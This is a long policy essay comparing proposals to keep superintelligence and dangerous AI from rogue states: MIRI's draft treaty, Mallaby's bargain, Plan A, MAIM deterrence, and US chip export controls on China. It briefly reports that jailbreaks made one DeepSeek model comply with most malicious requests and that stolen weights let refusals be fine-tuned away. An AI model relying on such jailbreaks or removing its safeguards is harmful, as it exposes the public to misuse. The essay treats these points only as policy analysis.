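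To enforce these limits, inspectors must know where the chips are. Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, power readings and limits on the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If the Council suspected a secret site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

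A hobbyist with 16 chips could not realistically break the ban, but a government could do so with a fairly small hidden cluster. At the speed assumed in the table, 1,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 chips but are unsure about one with 1,000.

The agreement would also restrict research. By one estimate the authors cite, better methods each year cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third of what it was, which would soon weaken a fixed limit in FLOP. The agreement would therefore ban work that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, spreads it across unmonitored sites or improves AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. This monitoring is conceivable because the leading AI companies have only about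 5,000 technical staff between them, but the authors admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to notice. The NPT contains no comparable ban on research. The nearest precedent the authors offer is a 1946 American law under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it.

Coalition members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states outside the coalition. Those states could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision, unless the coalition decided to stop that too. A post from MIRI's governance team describes further penalties, such as import bans on outsiders' AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere. An outsider's existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

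A member that wanted to leave the agreement would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice and sets no terms for the nuclear plants it has built, as North Korea showed when it withdrew in 2003.

If any state, member or not, kept pursuing superintelligence, members could take what the draft calls protective actions. Except in emergencies, they would start with measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the operation to take territory or change a regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

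North Korea and Iran are poor examples, by MIRI's own standard, of how the world can deal with states that pursue a forbidden technology, though MIRI's post presents them as good ones. The draft requires that nobody build a superintelligence even once. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, and inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the country was bombed. The draft's supporters have to argue that chips are easier to keep from such states than uranium, or that great powers would try much harder to stop superintelligence than they tried to stop the North Korean bomb.

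The design also relies on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. Once models can do a large share of AI research themselves, inspectors will have to monitor how people use them as well as how developers train them. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring use to be much harder.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on North Korea

MIRI's draft draws on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and Nate Soares, its president. They discuss North Korea in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website. They argue that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them on its enemies because it understands that nobody wins a nuclear war. They think creating a superintelligence with anything like present methods would itself be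 suicide, so the wish to survive should be enough to deter any government that understood the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ruler who doubted the danger of superintelligence would still have to deal with powers that believed in it. They imagine the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all convinced that their own lives depend on nobody building a superintelligence, and all saying they would act in self-defence. Even a ruler who disagreed, they think, probably wouldn't want to defy that coalition. If one did, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military force, and even war if the other side escalated. They cite the American strike on Iran as a precedent.

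The comparison with North Korea's restraint works only for leaders who think that building this technology is as deadly as firing a nuclear missile. North Korea did build its bomb, and an unused bomb is a valuable deterrent. A ruler who expected the same protection from a powerful AI would have the same motive to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to try if its leader thought AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They argue that the real odds are nothing like that.

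Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, which is much closer to the reckless leader's estimate than to their own. They argue that even this is far too high to accept. That argument might well persuade Washington and Beijing to want a ban, because they have a great deal to lose. But a government that expected to fall anyway could decide to take the same risk and break the ban, and enforcement against it would then depend almost entirely on coercion.

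How hard the coalition would push also depends on how serious its members think the danger is. Chinese leaders who thought their own survival was at stake would presumably press a client state harder than they pressed North Korea, but if they thought the danger was remote, they might again prioritise stability on their border.

### Versions that do not assume near-certain extinction

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reaches a similar conclusion because he fears terrorists and rogue states. He explained his view in the council's 2026 podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He worries most about powerful open-weight models, which nobody can switch off when an attack begins. Anthropic, by contrast, could cut off access for hackers who used Claude in a cyberattack in Mexico.

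An American ban on such models would achieve little if Chinese companies kept publishing theirs, so Mallaby wants both governments to agree to one. Almost every other country's AI sector needs American chips and data centres, and only China has any hope of building an alternative. He thinks the two governments could together impose the rule on all other countries. In return, they would help supply AI to any country that wanted it, provided that country did not use it in an open and dangerous form. He compares this to the NPT's offer of civilian nuclear power, a bargain he says worked "not badly".

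His guest, Chris McGuire, helped to run technology policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on nuclear arms control with Russia. McGuire shares the worry about open models but thinks that managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than keeping a large American lead. He says China sees arms control as something the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War, and points out that China joined the NPT only in 1992.

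McGuire does accept narrower cooperation between rivals. Washington and Moscow quietly worked together on permissive action links, coded locks that keep a thief or rogue officer from setting off a nuclear weapon. No government wants a model that makes biological weapons easy to produce, so he thinks the United States and China could act against that danger without any American concession on chips.

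If McGuire is right, containing small programmes requires less agreement between the United States and China than Mallaby supposes, which fits the history of the NPT. Mallaby's strongest point is that the United States can hardly expect much Chinese help in denying advanced chips to others while it uses chip controls to deny them to China.

In a 2024 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, the historian Niall Ferguson urged a new détente with China, a looser arrangement than a treaty. His model was the easing of tension that Henry Kissinger sought with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The two governments would remain rivals but negotiate on many subjects, including arms control and AI. Ferguson's concern is the relationship between the two powers, but the 1970s also provide a precedent for acting against small programmes. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union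 and other exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of nuclear equipment, and détente probably made that cooperation easier.

A proposal for an "NPT for AI" would apply the same idea to chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a new International AI Agency should certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only certified states could buy advanced chips in large quantities. The agreement would build on existing American export controls and could begin without Beijing's consent. Belfield also favours a frontier AI project run by the United States and its allies, which China is unlikely to regard as neutral.

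Without China, though, such an agreement would leave a source from which small programmes could get chips. McGuire estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce at most about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That is far too little to supply the world, but it would be plenty for one small programme.

The most recent version is *AI 2040*, a long scenario subtitled *Plan A* that the American non-profit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be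 more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

Kokotajlo defended Plan A in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. According to a summary of the interview, about 99 per cent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and verification equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, he sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

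Under Plan A, the leaders keep developing AI in view of one another, with far more chips than a hidden project running on smuggled hardware, so the project falls further behind. Under MIRI's halt, it would gain on them because they have stopped. A reader on AI Futures Project's blog quotes the Plan A scenario as giving a covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. Plan A is therefore a good answer to a state that wants to dominate others, but it helps less against one that loses control of its own system or releases a model that can guide a biological attack. Such a state could do great harm without being ahead of the leaders, although their stronger systems might help with defence.

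### What smaller states would get for joining

The AI proposals have close equivalents to the NPT's offer of peaceful technology, but most have nothing like its promise of disarmament:

| Arrangement | What a smaller state gives up | What it gets | What the leading powers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Nuclear weapons | Peaceful nuclear technology, and some assurance that its neighbours will hold back too | Nothing at once, but they promise to negotiate disarmament |
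| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, some research and unsupervised chip clusters | Supervised chips and continued use of existing AI | The same training runs and research |
| Mallaby's bargain | Powerful open-weight models | A supply of AI | Their own powerful open-weight models, while they keep closed ones |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Frontier AI without certified rules | The right to import advanced chips in quantity | Chip sales to uncertified states |
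| Plan A | Secret AI projects | A larger share of the power that AI brings | Speed and secrecy |

MIRI's post also proposes technical assistance and help with costs for poorer members, and says the founding members would pay for much of the early monitoring. This would be a decent offer for most countries. They were never going to train a frontier model, so they would give up very little and gain some assurance that nobody else was racing to build a system that might kill them.

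Chips would come with more conditions than reactors do. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could require devices that let the Executive Council remotely disable a member's chips if it could not verify how the member was using them. A small state would have to trust Washington and Beijing not to use this power in an unrelated dispute. The Paris Peace Forum already warns that countries that adopt foreign AI systems risk dependency and coercion.

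India has always refused to join the NPT because it lets five states keep what it forbids to everyone else, and an AI agreement written by two states would invite the same complaint. The substance of MIRI's draft is a good answer to this complaint, because the draft also forbids superintelligence to the United States and China, which would have to shut down the most valuable projects. Mallaby's bargain and the Secure Chips Agreement are more like the NPT, since the leaders could keep the strongest systems for themselves. Unlike the five nuclear powers, they would not even promise to give them up one day, so they would at least avoid the accusation of breaking such a promise, which the nuclear powers face at every NPT review conference.

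MIRI's draft distributes power much less equally. The two founders could amend the agreement on their own, while other members could only make recommendations. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could get less intrusive inspections, which MIRI admits might look unfair. The Council would judge whether a protective action had been justified, but because it acts by consensus, it could not condemn an American strike without American consent.

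Supporters can reply that an unequal treaty may still benefit the states it treats worse. The NPT has 191 parties because, on Coe and Vaynman's account of the superpowers' collusion, most states would rather live with a few nuclear powers than with many. By the same reasoning, a country with no chance of winning an AI race would be better off if there were no race.

But the NPT also left out India, Pakistan and Israel, and North Korea withdrew from it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists these four and warns that one superintelligence built outside the treaty would be about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. MIRI's post acknowledges that even harmless states outside the coalition would be a burden, because the coalition would have to watch them and members could move secret research to them. The coalition therefore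 has a practical reason to give other states a real say. The MIRI draft allows the Executive Council to take in more members, but only if the United States and China both agree.

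## The view that great powers will deter each other and jointly deny AI to rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China can restrain each other without signing an agreement, because each can already wreck the other's most ambitious AI projects. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, has no effect until both governments sign it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data. Their strategy has three parts: great powers deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, all states keep dangerous AI from terrorists and pariah states, and each state uses AI to strengthen its own economy and armed forces.

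The three authors oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended four months earlier. Such a project would need a data centre too big to hide, and they expect China would try to disable it rather than accept permanent inferiority.

### Why a state would sabotage its rival

A state that controlled a superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than other states could counter them, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. Its rivals would struggle to believe a promise to use the system peacefully, and the promise would not protect them if the builders lost control of it.

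Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that either country could pull so far ahead, since American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart when they wrote. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a lead of a few months could be enough once a country starts what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. Research might then speed up so much that the rival never caught up.

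The authors of the strategy therefore expect states to attack threatening projects, and they call the resulting situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
2. Covert sabotage. Hackers or insiders tamper with the weights or training data, so that the finished model performs badly. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.
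3. Open cyberattack. The attacker goes after a data centre's cooling system or the power plants that supply it, and accepts that the rival will notice.
4. Physical attack. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre. The authors think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The name MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAD a state holds back because its enemy would retaliate, whereas under MAIM it holds back because it expects to lose the project before finishing it. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM's mechanism preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

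*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) as a policy, so its proposals are meant to make this behaviour less dangerous. It recommends that governments tell each other in advance what would provoke each step of escalation. It also recommends that they build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and avoid fortifying them. Finally, it calls on governments to learn to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that only serves customers.

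James Fearon, a political scientist, disputes the premise in a paper in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that no AI could guarantee a first strike that destroys a well-protected nuclear arsenal, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could respond with decoys, submarines and mobile launchers. A country that reached AGI first still could not invade a nuclear power, so its rivals would have less reason to take extreme measures.

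Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if the strike was impossible. But he also gives reasons why China might not attack. Its leaders might be content to let the Americans develop AGI first, expecting to steal the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

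Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to the stakes as American ones. This is a good reason to expect the first step of the escalation ladder, and probably preparation for the second and third, but it is much weaker evidence that China would bomb an American data centre.

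### Keeping AI from rogue actors

The nonproliferation part of the strategy is aimed at rogue actors, meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Its authors worry most about AI that could help someone with little training to make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They borrow three kinds of control from earlier efforts against weapons of mass destruction:

| What to control | Precedent | Main measures |
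|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons | Records of who owns each chip, checks on buyers, action against smuggling, and chips that can report their location |
| Model weights | Secret information about weapons | Protection against hackers and against theft by staff |
| Use of the models | Companies that make DNA to order and refuse to supply known pathogens | Models that refuse dangerous requests, filters on what goes in and comes out, and identity checks on some customers |

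Each control covers a gap the others leave. A group with no chips can still steal a finished model, and a group that steals nothing can still misuse a model through its developer's website. But the third control fails once somebody has the weights and can fine-tune the refusals away.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China both want these controls for their own safety. A pathogen released by terrorists would spread across borders, so each government has a reason to guard its chips and models even if it distrusts the other. They cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid from 1991 to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union because a stolen warhead would have threatened Americans too.

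Nunn–Lugar is an imperfect precedent because it began after the Cold War, when Moscow badly needed the money. The 1977 Soviet tip-off to the United States about South Africa's nuclear test site fits the argument better because the two superpowers were still rivals and no treaty obliged Moscow to share its satellite intelligence.

Fearon also expects the countries at the frontier to share an interest in containing AI that can engineer chemical and biological weapons, as the superpowers did in nuclear nonproliferation. He is less confident that they could act on it. Wide access to AI for biology would probably bring enormous benefits, and a government would find it very hard to detect forbidden work among the legitimate research. The choice was much easier with nuclear technology, because few people outside the weapons business needed highly enriched uranium.

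In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a looser form of cooperation. Vaynman and Andrew Coe developed the theory of superpower collusion over the NPT. Vaynman and Volpe think a traditional arms-control treaty for AI would fail because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would have to look into each state's military and economic secrets. They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards for distinguishing military from civilian systems, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to rich markets. The cartel would be an example of rivals colluding on a narrow problem while competing on everything else, though it would not itself stop a terrorist from misusing a civilian model.

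MAIM differs mainly in its order of events from the view that an agreement must come first. Sebastian Mallaby wants Washington and Beijing to strike a bargain and then impose it on everyone else. Under MAIM, each side starts by acting alone, spying on its rival, threatening sabotage and securing its own chips and weights. Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections to follow, because two states that can already disable each other's projects would rather see what the other is doing than guess. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without some means of detecting and stopping violations.

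MIRI's plan also ultimately relies on force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that the members of an international moratorium should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". But under MIRI's plan a coalition would enforce a published limit, while under basic MAIM each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

A shared interest in keeping AI from rogue actors may also be too weak on its own. If China guards its models carefully and an American company does not, terrorists will go to the American company, and China's precautions will do little to protect it. Coe and Vaynman, writing about the NPT, argue that the superpowers acted against determined states partly because each could count on the other to do the same. Rivals can build that confidence without a treaty, but each needs some way to see what the other is doing.

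MAIM is hard to reconcile with keeping model weights secret. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax and that well-resourced states can get at their information. They count this in favour of deterrence, because spies who can get into a project can watch and disrupt it. But North Korea also has skilled hackers, so the strategy needs companies secure enough to keep out a small state but not a large one. It is not obvious that such a level of security exists or that a company could maintain it.

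The third part of the strategy, competitiveness, has less to do with small programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home, in case China blockades or invades Taiwan, and to adopt AI in its armed forces, including in drones. They also call for laws to govern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. This rivalry would continue under MAIM, which is meant to stop only bids for dominance. A rival that sees a new data centre would therefore have to work out whether it is part of ordinary competition or a bid for dominance.

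### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

In 1949 the United States discovered the first Soviet nuclear test within weeks. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how British and American weather aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive particles from the explosion. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that their monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. Superintelligence will leave no such trace, according to the essay, and even its makers may take time to recognise what they have. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 showed how easily a government can misjudge a rival's progress.

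Jason Ross Arnold develops the same objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published Hendrycks's reply. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to see. Progress might also come too fast for spies to report, and at least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, many of them at several sites. Spying can make matters worse, because an agent who is watching a rival's project looks much like one who is stealing from it.

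Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, take it for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had won. Because the second mistake could be fatal, a frightened government has a reason to risk the first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that rivals would be just as frightened if nobody had written the strategy, and that openness about data centres would calm them. Their reply is fair but limited. They also concede that MAIM is stable only if the two sides are open with each other, and some of the tools needed for this, such as inspection by AI, did not exist when Arnold wrote.

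### What would trigger an attack

Critics also say that MAIM has no clear line that a state must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as that line. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could let states draw an earlier line if they needed one.

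They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no enemy has yet shut down the American power grid.

However, a blackout is easy to recognise, whereas AI can take over research gradually. A company whose models did nine-tenths of the work would not have crossed a line drawn at full autonomy, although much of the acceleration its rivals feared might already have happened. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. They expect governments to clarify their limits in continuing talks. If talks fail, they expect a rival to learn from the first small acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line. But covert sabotage is designed to look like an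 accident, so the rival might not recognise it as a warning.

### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

A state could try to protect its project by building the data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling the data centre and replacing outdated chips would be difficult. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in, and an enemy could attack the chip factories or the power supply. Spreading the work over many sites would reduce the damage from any one attack, but the chips would still come from the same few suppliers.

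These obstacles mostly take time and money to overcome, so they are more likely to slow a rich state than to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja think the delay itself is useful, because a rival that spent years fortifying its data centres while refusing to talk would give other states plenty of warning about its intentions.

Some RAND researchers instead want states to make their AI harder to destroy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry and recommend a more resilient AI sector, so that attacking it would seem less worthwhile. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

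The Cold War supports both sides of this argument. Stability depended on weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, and on populations that could not. Whether data centres should be vulnerable depends on whether they are more like the weapons or the populations. If a finished superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, protecting the project is as threatening as building a perfect missile defence. If Fearon is right that it would not, protecting the project is the safer policy because it removes the temptation to strike first.

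Mueller, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman have also questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anybody. A state loses its project whether it halts voluntarily or is successfully attacked, so it might as well carry on. A simple calculation shows the strength of this objection. Suppose that a project costs *c*, success is worth *V* to the state, and rivals stop the project with probability *q*. If losing the project is the only penalty, the attempt is worthwhile whenever (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *c*. For a project that costs $100 billion and a prize that the leader values at $10 trillion, sabotage would have to work more than 99 per cent of the time to make the attempt not worthwhile.

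Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced despite the threat. It would push the state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If the state still refused to negotiate, others would be justified in considering "sober next steps". This would raise the cost of the project and add a penalty beyond losing it. But the added penalty would come mostly from the highest steps of the escalation ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

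Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter, because the project is wrecked whoever did it. That is true of the project, but a government that blamed the wrong country could retaliate against it, and an attacker who expected to stay anonymous might strike too readily. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would cost very little, in which case even a small chance of success could be enough to tempt someone.

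### A small state with nuclear weapons

The strategy's first defence against a North Korean AI programme is to deny it chips and model weights. Sabotage would matter only if that failed. The lower steps of the escalation ladder might then work quite well, because a small programme would have few spare chips and could not openly buy more. Damage that delayed an American company by a month could set it back much longer.

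The upper steps would be far more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of preemption is Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. North Korea has them, and it declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered the command system for its nuclear forces. According to the Modern War Institute's essay, this hints that North Korea might automate part of its arsenal. An attacker who disabled a data centre in Pyongyang would have to be sure that the damage did not spread to military networks and that the North Koreans did not mistake the attack for the start of a larger one.

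China and the United States could also retaliate against each other with nuclear weapons, so this danger is not limited to small states. But each also has valuable AI projects that the other can threaten. North Korea has hardly any, so it could sabotage American data centres without fear of losing its own. The threat of malfunction would not be mutual, and the great powers would have to fall back on sanctions or military threats, which did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

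A weak nuclear state might itself attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a poor AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The same reasoning applies to North Korea, whose leaders already assume that stronger countries want to overthrow them. A stable balance between the United States and China would not reassure them if they expected either country to get superintelligence.

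Fearon's argument makes this less likely. He thinks that even if AGI transformed a country's arms industry, that country would not gain much ability to take over or coerce "a North Korea". If the leaders of such a state agree, they don't need to build a superintelligence or go to war to stop anyone else from building one. Their nuclear weapons would also help them resist pressure to give up an AI programme, including one for designing pathogens.

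Such a programme might not need a large data centre. A stolen model running on a modest number of chips would be a small target for sabotage, and the thieves could keep copies of the weights elsewhere. Sabotage threatens big projects, so against a side programme like this the strategy depends almost entirely on the weights having been kept secure.

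## The view that China is itself the proliferator to be held back

In proposals for a treaty or mutual deterrence, China is the second great power and helps keep dangerous AI from everyone else. Others who use the nuclear comparison liken China to North Korea. In January 2026, as the Trump administration was easing its limits on chip sales, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview at Davos that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO says selling advanced AI chips to China is 'crazy'*. He repeated the comparison that month in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Supporters of the sales argue that America wins if the world runs on American technology, which Amodei compares to arming North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

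Among those who might use AI to seize power, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, because it already runs a high-tech surveillance state and governs the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. Democracies with advanced AI come second. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third, since they could seize the data centres and run the models there, although they could not build better models. He notes that North Korea has no significant AI industry, and he does not consider it as strong as China. He sees small states as minor contenders for power, but worries separately about individuals who use AI to make biological weapons.

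China's own bomb is a closer precedent than North Korea's. The Soviet Union helped the Chinese programme in the 1950s but withdrew its support in 1959 and 1960. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping the programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. China tested a device in October 1964 and later became one of the five legitimate nuclear powers under the NPT. Denying help to a large and determined country slowed it but did not stop it. Amodei can reply that he is asking only for a delay of a few years.

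### Why denial might work better for chips than for plutonium

A country that wants to stay at the frontier of AI needs more compute each year, whereas a state that has made enough plutonium for a bomb can keep the bomb without making more. In January 2025 Amodei argued that the systems of 2026 and 2027 would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*. A company that gets tens of thousands of chips despite the controls might therefore keep up one year and fall behind the next.

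Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of the chipmakers' plans in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chris McGuire gives the same figure for 2026. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and they struggle to mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also expects the American advantage to compound, because more chips let researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI models are beginning to do some of that research.

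Supporters of denial want to use the lead to build more carefully and to bargain. In his January essay, Amodei saw no way to convince autocracies to stop, because nobody could enforce a halt, but he thought that denying them chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer to use for safety. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its controls. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues expect a longer lead to give Washington more leverage in international negotiations and more time to manage the risks. McGuire takes a similar position.

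A close race could also make everyone less careful. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any results of safety evaluations. American government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends, but it did not run the DeepSeek test.

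Amodei also thinks two equally powerful AI states would be less stable than two nuclear ones, because each might believe it could win, according to podcast remarks reported in The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China*. His January essay suggests that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disrupt the satellites that detect launches. James Fearon's doubts about a disarming first strike apply here too. If nuclear deterrence would survive powerful AI, a China whose AI matched that of the United States would be much less frightening.

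But the argument from growing demand applies only to the frontier. The compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls each year, to about a third of the previous year's amount according to an estimate in MIRI's draft treaty. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train now would take about 1,100 in two years. Denial might therefore keep China behind the United States for a long time but only delay when China, or a much smaller state, can train a model that helps to design a pathogen.

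### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The United States began restricting AI chips by performance in October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times since:

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and of advanced chip-making tools | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which exchange data with other chips more slowly |
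| October 2023 | Extended the ban to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the much slower H20 for China |
| January 2025 | Announced the AI Diffusion Rule, with caps on chip exports to most of the world | The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could not sell |
| July and August 2025 | Let H20 sales resume, with 15 per cent of the revenue going to the government | Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it |
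| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government | A rule in January 2026 limited sales to half the number sold to American customers |

The gap in the first rules was important because DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and V3 came close to the American frontier at the end of 2024. Many commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed, but Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the company's releases made the controls more important.

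The H200 decision was the largest loosening so far, since that chip has between six and seven times the raw processing speed of the H20. Trump's government takes a quarter of the proceeds, so he evidently does not see the sale as Amodei does. By September 2026 he was still blocking exports of the most advanced chips and chip-making equipment but remained open to H200 sales, and Beijing had avoided the H200 to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. A truce between the two governments keeps those exports flowing.

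The AI Diffusion Rule was the only one of these measures that applied to small states in general. It capped exports to roughly 150 countries (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). Microsoft said the rule went further than security required, and Amodei called it a less immediate concern for him. Since the rule was withdrawn, the United States has focused its policy on China and a few other adversaries, and has treated most small states as customers.

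### What the controls have achieved

After four years of controls, Chinese models are still behind American ones, but not by much. Anthropic puts the American lead at several months or more, though it says such estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models, He's Against Selling Chips to China* (2026) describes as ranking above most models from large American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

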